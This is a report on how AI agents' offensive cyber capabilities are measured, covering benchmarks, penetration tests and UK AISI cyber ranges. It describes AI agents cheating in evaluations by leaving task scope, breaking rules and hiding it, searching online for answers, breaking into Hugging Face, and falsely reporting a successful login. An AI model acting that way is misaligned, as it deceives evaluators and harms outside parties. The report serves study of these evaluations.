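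Peters called the study a rough research note and acknowledged its weaknesses. Each model attempted each task only once, so luck could affect the ranking. He thought chance probably explained why o4-mini, a small model, ranked slightly ahead of larger ones. Cybench supplied human times measured in real contests, but Peters estimated most of the others with help from AI, and he is a software engineer, not a security specialist.

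Peters and Jack Payne then planned a larger study with several attempts per task, time estimates from a professional and tasks built on real flaws. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters says his grants led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Lyptus published its own study in 2026, with 291 tasks and ten professional security specialists. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

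| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, models from 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The two estimates that cover only recent models, AISI's 4.7 months and Lyptus's 5.7, are fairly close. They are some evidence that progress sped up, but they aren't entirely independent, because both studies use METR's method and test models from the same few developers. Lyptus also found that open-source models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. That is one doubling on its recent trend, so at a given date the best open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

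The studies agree much less about the horizons themselves. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, whereas AISI put it at over an hour at about the same time. Lyptus's figure for models released in February 2026 is about three hours, some 30 times Peters's figure for models eight months older. At Peters's doubling rate, that growth would have taken about two years, so most of the gap must come from differences in how the researchers measured.

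One cause is whom they count as skilled. Peters used the fastest team's times in a contest as his main reference, and agreed in a discussion of his results that this could be a large part of why his horizons were so short. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) shows the same problem within a single competition, where the AI's estimated horizon changed with the share of top human teams counted as experts.

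This problem affects the horizon more than the doubling time. If the fastest team always takes a fifth as long as an ordinary specialist, every horizon shrinks to a fifth and the doubling time stays the same. But if the fastest team's lead is greater on long tasks than on short ones, the doubling time changes too. Comparing doubling times across these studies is therefore safer than comparing horizons, though the doubling times are not exact either.

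### How the token budget changes the result

The token budget can matter as much as the choice of model. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, which would take about ten months with a fixed budget at the rate of one doubling every 5.7 months.

On a hard task, an agent may have to read a long program, test several ideas and discard most of them, and everything it reads and writes uses tokens. If it runs out, it scores zero even if it was close to the answer. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing an agent on a small token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

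They also found that newer models usually make better use of large token budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A test with a fixed limit can therefore understate progress. For example, an old model might solve 40% of tasks with two million tokens and 45% with 50 million, while a new one might solve 50% and 85%. A test limited to two million tokens would show a gap of 10 percentage points, but the gap would be 40 points for anyone who pays for 50 million.

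AISI says that raising the token limit also changes the doubling time it measures for the best models. It considers 2.5 million tokens a relatively low limit and has used up to 100 million on its simulated networks. It keeps the low limit because this lets it compare models and leaves enough failures to calculate a time horizon. Its published trend therefore describes agents with a small token budget, and a state or a well-funded criminal group could afford more.

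McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish performance across a range of budgets rather than a single score. Results at low budgets are informative about attackers with little money, who may attempt many cheap attacks, and results at high budgets about attackers who will spend heavily on one target. Both kinds of attacker might care less about the model's horizon than about the cost of breaking into one more system, which a single score doesn't show.

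### Leaked solutions and broken rules

Contestants often publish their solutions to CTF tasks, so a model may have seen the answers in its training data. Peters considered it nearly certain that many of his tasks were in the models' training data. He cited research in which such leaks raised scores by up to about 14 percentage points on some tasks and made no noticeable difference on others.

Leaks can also make progress look faster than it is. A model trained in 2025 might already be familiar with a 2023 contest that was new to a model trained before it, so the newer model would have an advantage even if it were no better at hacking. Evaluators can avoid this by writing their own tasks and keeping them private. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which should also make leaks less likely.

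Agents can also look up solutions during the test. Peters caught models searching the web for published answers several times before he restricted their internet access. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that agents that can run code or go online have many more opportunities to find solutions the evaluators did not intend.

AISI studied this behaviour in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Its CTF tasks require agents to hack, but each task has rules and a defined scope, and nobody prompted the agents to cheat. AISI counted an agent as cheating if it left that scope or broke the rules, whether or not this helped. It had another AI model review the record of each run for such attempts.

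All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

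The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. Even if the runs are independent, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the order of models with similar rates could be due to chance. The true rates may be higher, since the reviewing model could have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats. It thinks the rate depends largely on how a developer trains a model.

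These attempts may not have inflated the scores. AISI's staff also read the records by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating affected those results. But this check depends on people noticing the cheating, because the models did not reliably admit to it and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so a single missed case on one of them could matter a good deal.

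An agent that cheats by ignoring the limits of its task can also have real consequences for people outside the test, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A CTF score measures how well an agent can hack, but not whether it will stay within those limits.

### Targets that don't fight back

In most CTF tests, nobody watches the logs, patches the vulnerability mid-attack or locks the agent out after repeated failures. Such a test therefore resembles an attack in which failed attempts never alert the defender.

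A CTF task is also known to contain a flaw. The task's designer gave the lighthouse keeper's diary a weak cipher, so the agent can keep looking until it finds the weakness. Someone attacking a real company doesn't know which of its thousands of programs are vulnerable, or whether any are. They also have to decide when to give up, which CTF tasks rarely test.

A high score on a capture-the-flag (CTF) test also doesn't show that an agent can carry out an attack with many stages. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.2-Codex, a model OpenAI released in December 2025, performed well on separate security tasks but completed none of the longer scenarios, which required it to combine techniques into a whole attack. Later models have completed such scenarios on simulated networks, so the best agents no longer have this limit. But CTF scores alone would not have revealed the limit or when models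 overcame it.

CTF tasks measure only how well AI can attack. RAND, a US research organisation, argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that such tests leave out the help AI may give defenders.

In other respects, CTF tasks may be harder than real attacks. Designers make them to challenge skilled contestants, whereas many organisations run software with old, well-known flaws and some employees choose weak passwords. An agent with a short horizon on CTF tasks could therefore still damage such organisations. Even a perfect score would not rule out failure against a well-maintained system in which nobody has planted a flaw.

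## Tests built on real software flaws and live networks

Researchers can test agents on real programming mistakes instead of planted flaws. They take a flaw from a public record, restore the software as it was before the fix, and let an agent attack that copy while a grading program checks the result.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) describes an example from Lunary, a platform for people who build AI applications. One version of Lunary's code let users delete other organisations' projects because it never checked who owned them. The researchers restored that version, filled its database and wrote their own attack to confirm that the flaw could still be exploited. To test an agent, the grader runs the agent's attack on both the flawed version and a copy with the missing check added. If the project is deleted in the flawed version but not in the repaired copy, the agent has exploited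 this flaw rather than another.

In some tests the agent gets a description of the flaw, and in others it has to find the flaw unaided. An agent with a description is like an attacker who has read a public warning and hopes that some owners haven't installed the patch. In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an agent using GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of flaws with a description and 3.5% without one.

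### Three ways to build the test

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 web application flaws from a vulnerability database that the US government maintains, each with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Rebuilding the application and reproducing the attack took 5 to 24 hours of work per flaw.

CyberGym is far larger because its makers automated most of that work. The flaws it uses come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs and records which ones make them crash. The agent receives the code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers the same crash. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

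BountyBench uses flaws for which someone received a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay to outsiders who report security problems. It has separate tasks for finding, exploiting and patching flaws.

| | CVE-Bench | CyberGym | BountyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 flaws | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects | 40 flaws in 25 systems |
| Source | US government database | Google's OSS-Fuzz | Public bounty reports |
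| What counts as success | Any of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files or logging in as administrator | An input that crashes the flawed version but not the fixed one | A working attack, or a patch that stops the known attack and passes the software's tests |
| Best early score | 13%, with a description and five attempts | 22%, for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 flaws | 12.5% for finding, 67.5% for exploiting and 90% for patching, with up to three attempts |

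Scores on CVE-Bench and CyberGym soon rose. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a CVE-Bench score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI gave the model no descriptions of the flaws but tested it on only 34 of the 40. Even if the model had failed on the other six, its score would have been about 77%. A bigger concern is that OpenAI used the benchmark's original version. An audit later found problems with how that version judged success, and the benchmark's maintainers tightened the rules, so some of the successes might not count today.

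Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an article by the security company depthfirst. In August another security company, TrendAI, claimed a score more than 12 percentage points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 84.5%. About 30% of TrendAI's solutions did not use a language model, so its score partly measures conventional tools, which had originally found every flaw in the set.

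Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, treats CyberGym as essentially saturated. It estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, which would make 95% the highest expected score, and TrendAI's claimed score is above that. The BountyBench scores in the table are for models from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

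### Why a bounty is not a measure of harm

The bounties in BountyBench range from $10 to $30,485, and Zhang and colleagues add up those for the flaws that agents found or patched. The best agent at finding flaws, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, earned a notional $3,720 for about $123 of computing. Codex with o4-mini patched $14,422 worth of flaws for about $21. The paper also gives totals of $9,700 for finding and $69,508 for patching, but these combine eight agents' results, so a flaw that all eight patched counts eight times. No single agent's total reached $30,485, so none earned the largest bounty.

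The bounty paid for reporting a flaw depends on more than the damage an attack could do. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) models how a software maker would set it. In the model, the best bounty for a severe flaw rises with the cost of an attack and with what a criminal could gain from one, but falls by 50 cents for every extra dollar's worth of reputation the finder gets from the report. A famous company can therefore pay less than an obscure one for an equally dangerous flaw. Volunteers who maintain a free program may be able to offer only $100 for a flaw that could shut down a hospital. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their totals leave out the harm from attacks, and they put no dollar value on the exploitation task.

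BountyBench's scores are weak evidence that AI favours defenders. The three commercial coding agents patched 87.5% to 90% of the flaws and exploited only 32.5% to 57.5%, but they were told which flaw to patch, and the grader tried only one known attack against each patch. Zhang and colleagues warn that some patches may leave the flaw partly open or break something else. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) drew on benchmarks, earlier research and a survey of experts, and concluded that AI's capabilities and uses in attack were ahead of those in defence.

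### Agents and professionals on a university network

A restored application runs with no neighbouring machines or users. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford, used a live network instead. Agents and ten security professionals looked for flaws in a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and an account with a student's access rights, and was asked to work for at least ten hours.

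The researchers tested six existing agents and one they built, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to other agents, with up to eight running at once, and a separate component checks their findings before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. Participants earned points for each valid flaw based on its technical difficulty and severity.

| Place out of 15 | Participant | Flaws reported | Share valid | Score |
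|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models beat nine of the ten professionals, but it finished only 5.2 points ahead of the next one. A single critical flaw earns eight points for severity alone, so one more could have put that person ahead. The professional who won had also explored the network from outside before the official start, which may have widened their lead. Lin and colleagues say their sample was too small for adequate statistical tests.

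Of ARTEMIS's 11 reports, two were false in the better version and five in the GPT-5 version, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no false reports. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the server had rejected the password and returned ARTEMIS to the login page.

ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces, and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through one. But it broke into an old server that none of the professionals could. Their browsers refused to load the server's outdated page, and ARTEMIS did not need a browser. When the researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. The researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them.

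The paper's abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over the ten hours, each valid flaw cost about $66 to find with the better version, $30 with the cheaper one, and $87 with an average professional at $60 an hour. These figures leave out the researcher who watched each agent throughout, ready to stop it. Paying that researcher $60 an hour would double the hourly cost of the better version and more than quadruple that of the cheaper one.

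The strongest argument for tests on live networks is a comparison of two agents that both used GPT-5. On Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent 19.4. The software around the model made much more difference during ten hours of work on an unfamiliar network than on short puzzles. It also affected safeguards. Claude Code and another existing agent refused the task, but ARTEMIS used the same models and met no refusals.

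However, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The study therefore shows that agents from mid-2025 could match good professionals at finding flaws, but not that they could do so unnoticed.

### What real flaws leave out

Because the flaws come from public records, the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Wang and colleagues compared results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference for any of the four models. But the check could easily have missed an effect. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the 142 newer ones, a sample so small that even a gap of that size could be due to chance.

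Results from 2026 give more cause for concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 39% on flaws from June to August 2026, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell further, from 78.5% to 5.5%. Familiarity with the old flaws may explain part of these drops, but the new ones may also be harder, and the scoring may differ. Epoch AI explains that ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full code execution.

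Researchers can also test agents only on what they can reproduce. CVE-Bench leaves out commercial software and any flaw its makers couldn't reproduce. CyberGym covers only memory errors that cause a detectable crash, mostly in C and C++ programs. Lin and colleagues point out that most real breaches involve live systems, where intruders reuse stolen passwords, combine configuration mistakes and deceive employees. A high benchmark score may therefore overstate how well an agent would do against unfamiliar software, and an agent with a low score may be more dangerous to a careless company than its score suggests.

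The agent can also count on a flaw being there, as in a capture-the-flag task. Irregular's FrontierCyber test removes that assurance by using real software and hardware with no planted flaws or planned attack route. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates on the first three levels were 14%, 15% and 17%. Agents can therefore break into systems that nobody prepared for them, though much less reliably than their CyberGym scores suggest.

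Crashing a program is also much easier than taking control of it. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the core of Linux, and the agent must use each flaw to run its own code. Claude Mythos Preview, which had scored 83.1% on CyberGym, produced working exploits for 157 of the flaws, or about 17%. Part of the shortfall comes from flaws that can't be exploited this way. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that they thought 60% to 70% of the flaws could be, which would put the model's success rate on those at about 27%. Astra has since scored 42.4% on the full set.

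None of these tests requires the agent to make money from what it does. The nearest exception is Anthropic's benchmark of 405 smart contracts, programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Exploiting one can move the money directly, so the agent does not have to find a buyer for stolen files or negotiate a ransom. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability tested. But thieves had already exploited all 405 contracts between 2020 and 2025, so the model may have been trained on accounts of the thefts.

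### Flaws that agents found for defenders

Some of these tests have had effects outside the laboratory. In CyberGym, agents trying to reproduce old flaws sometimes crashed programs that had already been patched. Wang and colleagues traced these crashes to 18 incomplete patches and nine previously unknown flaws, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

They then had agents search 431 projects for new flaws without giving them any descriptions. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and GPT-5 caused 56. After checking by hand, the researchers confirmed 25 distinct flaws, which made 34 with the earlier nine. Maintainers had patched ten of them when the paper was written.

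DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a competition for this kind of work, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that combined language models with older testing tools and worked without human help. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers in open-source software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for real flaws. These patches are proposals until the software's maintainers accept them.

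In late 2024, Google reported that its agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. People had directed the search by giving the agent recent changes to the code and asking it to look for related problems. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before the flawed code reached an official release.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is much larger. It gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

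The surge does not show how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws than earlier models. Epoch AI notes that spending on the search also rose sharply, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Of the five flaws Mythos Preview reported to them, one was real, and it was minor. Epoch AI's count also covers recorded flaws, not installed repairs.

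Defensive discovery is still a serious candidate for the first direct consequence. Big Sleep's find led to a fix in SQLite, which other people use. That fix came about a year before Anthropic disclosed the campaign against some 30 organisations. People chose Big Sleep's target and fixed the flaw, but people also chose the campaign's targets. If benefits count as well as harms, the SQLite fix is evidence against the claim that offensive cyber came first, because the agent was working for defenders.

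A large-scale benefit is harder to show because many organisations are slow to install patches. *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025) puts the average delay at hospitals at 471 days, which leaves attackers plenty of time to work backwards from a patch to the flaw. Finding more flaws could therefore lead to more break-ins at organisations that patch slowly, even as it makes faster ones safer.

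## Simulated company networks

Evaluators also test agents on cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, because an attacker can rarely reach the files worth stealing by exploiting a single flaw. Specialists built AISI's first ranges by arranging machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain that runs from initial access to a final goal.

An agent in a range has to plan, because many of the machines it can reach won't help it get further into the network. It also has to recover from errors, such as by noticing and restoring a lost connection it depends on. And it has to use what it learned on one machine against another. In an invented example, an agent takes over a museum's ticket server and finds a password in a maintenance file. The password is no use on the ticket server, but the technician who wrote the file also maintains the archive and uses the same password there. If the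 agent doesn't think to try it on the archive, or has lost track of it six hours later, it doesn't get past the ticket server.

Evaluators can count how far along the chain each attempt got, so a failed run tells them more than a failed capture-the-flag task does.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records the first complete solution, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

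Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack. A real intruder who got that far might already have found something worth stealing.

In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Because all 32 steps must succeed, raising each step's reliability from about 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to increase the success rate from 30% to 60%.

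Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at this range. A model with a 45% chance of completing the range on each attempt would complete it three or fewer times in ten about 27% of the time, and six or more times about 26% of the time. Results on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology (the computers that control physical machinery), are stronger evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete that range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version of Mythos Preview never completed it.

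The model failed earlier on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so that failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. An evaluator who tests a model only once can miss such an improvement, since this one came between two versions of the same model.

Both ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, and neither has defensive software or anyone watching. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems from inside the network. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

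### Zero Energy

AISI's next ranges were harder. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

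Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* draws on AISI's technical report to describe Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own accounts and administrators. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity.

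The models started on an attacker's machine connected to the network, without any login details. AISI asked them to obtain the password hash of the research network's main administrator account and gave them no hints. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can sometimes use it in place of the password.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
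| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

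GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is far more reliable than the 3 in 10 that Mythos Preview managed on an easier range eight months earlier. Astra may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time.

The $168 would pay a professional for less than three hours of work at $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues used in their study of a university network. But it covers only the model's computing. An attacker would also need access to a model without safeguards and a way into the target.

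The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain. On Irregular's separate tasks simulating network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time on average and GPT-6 Astra 100%. If Zero Energy required 20 such tasks in a row, compounding would reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to about 29%, not to zero. Zero Energy's steps may be harder than Irregular's tasks, or it may require something that GPT-5.6 Sol can't do.

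The behaviour AISI observed in the Astra models suggests the latter. Help Net Security reports that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, where an agent could succeed by finding flaws that the designers had left for it. In Zero Energy, the agent had to work out an attack that nobody had prepared.

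### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

The most serious problem was an error in the configuration of the range's router. AISI meant the models to break into outward-facing machines first and work inwards from there, but the error let them make their connections look as though they came from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services, including the servers that control logins, without taking over any outward-facing machine. Mathur quotes AISI calling this "a position of assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details.

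Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that the models could have broken in from outside. AISI's two earlier ranges also start from inside the network, so Zero Energy is still comparable with them in this respect. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test each starting position separately.

AISI also had to switch off some Windows protections because they did not work well with the way it ran its simulated machines. These included Credential Guard, which makes stored login details harder to steal. Since the goal was to obtain a credential, this may have made some routes easier. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the models might have used flaws that a careful company would have fixed by December.

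AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not what a customer could get the public versions to do. But the models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI also says better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines. Most organisations rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security, so the models' success is weak evidence about attacks on cloud systems. But the network also lacked the old software and forgotten servers that make many real networks easier to attack.

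### How the NCSC read the result

In a post published alongside AISI's report, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up in capability. But he said it was not proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also said it was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, the people who monitor a network and respond to intrusions.

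Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, and noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. His view is an informed judgement about ordinary companies, not a measured success rate, and it is compatible with his caution about hardened ones.

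Haigh expects open-weight models to reach similar capabilities during 2027. He advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advised them to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, remove unnecessary internet connections, and take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them.

This consequence is precautionary and mild, because a government agency responded to a capability that evaluators had seen only in a simulation, and it gave advice rather than imposing rules. Haigh acknowledged that the measures were not new, though the urgency was. The test may matter more for how developers classify their models. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, says the results support OpenAI's own assessment that both Astra models reach its "critical" threshold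 for cybersecurity.

### An open range from Fudan University

AISI designs its ranges, runs the tests and publishes the results, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In June, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai released an alternative, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, that other researchers can download and run.

One part tests how well agents can get in. It contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The researchers planted 36 of the vulnerabilities, 56 were already public and 18 were undisclosed. In the hardest setting, the agent receives only the application's address. The other part tests what agents do next, in eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Of these machines, 43 are on an attack route and 113 are decoys, so an agent choosing at random would pick a useful one about 28% of the time.

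The grading software checks for evidence that the attack worked, such as a marker file that the agent could create only after taking over a machine. Each system made three attempts, and the scores are averages.

| Model and agent software | Web vulnerabilities exploited | Network tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.6% | 15.0% |
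| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7's score excludes 12 network runs in which it refused to continue. GPT-5.5's scores rose to 33.0% on the web applications and 46.3% on the networks when it had the most detailed hints about where the weaknesses were. It still failed more than half of the network tasks, so finding the weaknesses was only part of its difficulty.

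GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the network tasks on an average attempt and 43.9% in at least one of three attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been about 68%. Failures were evidently concentrated in certain tasks, some of which GPT-5.5 never completed.

The run logs show skills that single tasks don't test. In one network, GPT-5.5 took over a server, found an administrator's login details in its database and used them to enter a system in the next part of the network. It reached a third part but never obtained the login details for the last machine. In another network, agents took over the company's internal wiki but failed to search it thoroughly for passwords, including one that would have opened the code repository, where the next flaw was. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for this kind of work, failed there too.

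Agents also wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. Liu and colleagues think an experienced professional would choose targets better, by considering what each machine does and what access to it might lead to. They conclude that the systems they tested cannot yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

These scores can't be compared directly with the results on Zero Energy, because the Fudan team tested older models and limited each network task to two hours and 500 steps. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a two-hour limit would have ruled out all twelve of its successes. The Fudan tasks also don't include attacks on the Windows systems that manage company accounts, which were the main target in Zero Energy.

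### The missing defenders

In AISI's first two ranges, an agent could set off any number of alarms without consequence. After the April tests, AISI said it would evaluate models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy provided only part of this. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI investigated alerts, locked accounts or disconnected a machine.

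The absence of defenders matters more for a slow attack than for a fast one. The table assumes that defenders have a fixed chance of noticing the agent each hour and stop it as soon as they do. It gives the chance that an otherwise successful attack finishes unnoticed, for three of the durations recorded on Zero Energy.

| Chance of detection per hour | 5.3 hours, fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run | 15.4 hours, median GPT-6.2 Astra run | 42.6 hours, median GPT-6 Astra run |
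|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 20% | 31% | 3% | under 0.01% |

AISI did not measure these chances of detection, and in practice they would change from hour to hour. An agent may spend much of its time analysing data on its own machine, where defenders can't see it. It might also work more slowly if its instructions told it to stay hidden. Still, the difference between the two Astra models would matter much more on a monitored network than on Zero Energy, where both solved every completed run.

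Some of the Fudan networks have honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to expose intruders, and software that blocks common attack tools. In selected networks, an AI agent plays the defender and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. Liu and colleagues found that when antivirus software deleted a malicious file, the attacking agents could alter the file and quickly regain access. But the agents also triggered honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs. The overall success rates combine defended and undefended networks, so they don't show how many attacks the defences stopped.

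The agents therefore seem better at getting past automatic blocks than at staying unnoticed, and this may still be true of newer models. In Irregular's separate evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although only GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy.

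## Trials comparing people with AI, people without it, and AI alone

AISI's test on Zero Energy shows what the Astra models could do alone. As Help Net Security notes, AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker.

A model can be a capable agent and still provide little uplift to people. Suppose a model acting as an agent breaks into a practice network 90% of the time, while 5% of novices can do it unaided. If the novices get the same model only as a chatbot, they may ask the wrong questions and mistype the commands it suggests. Perhaps 15% succeed, an uplift of only 10 percentage points. A model that never completes an attack alone can still provide a lot of uplift if it explains the one step where most people get stuck.

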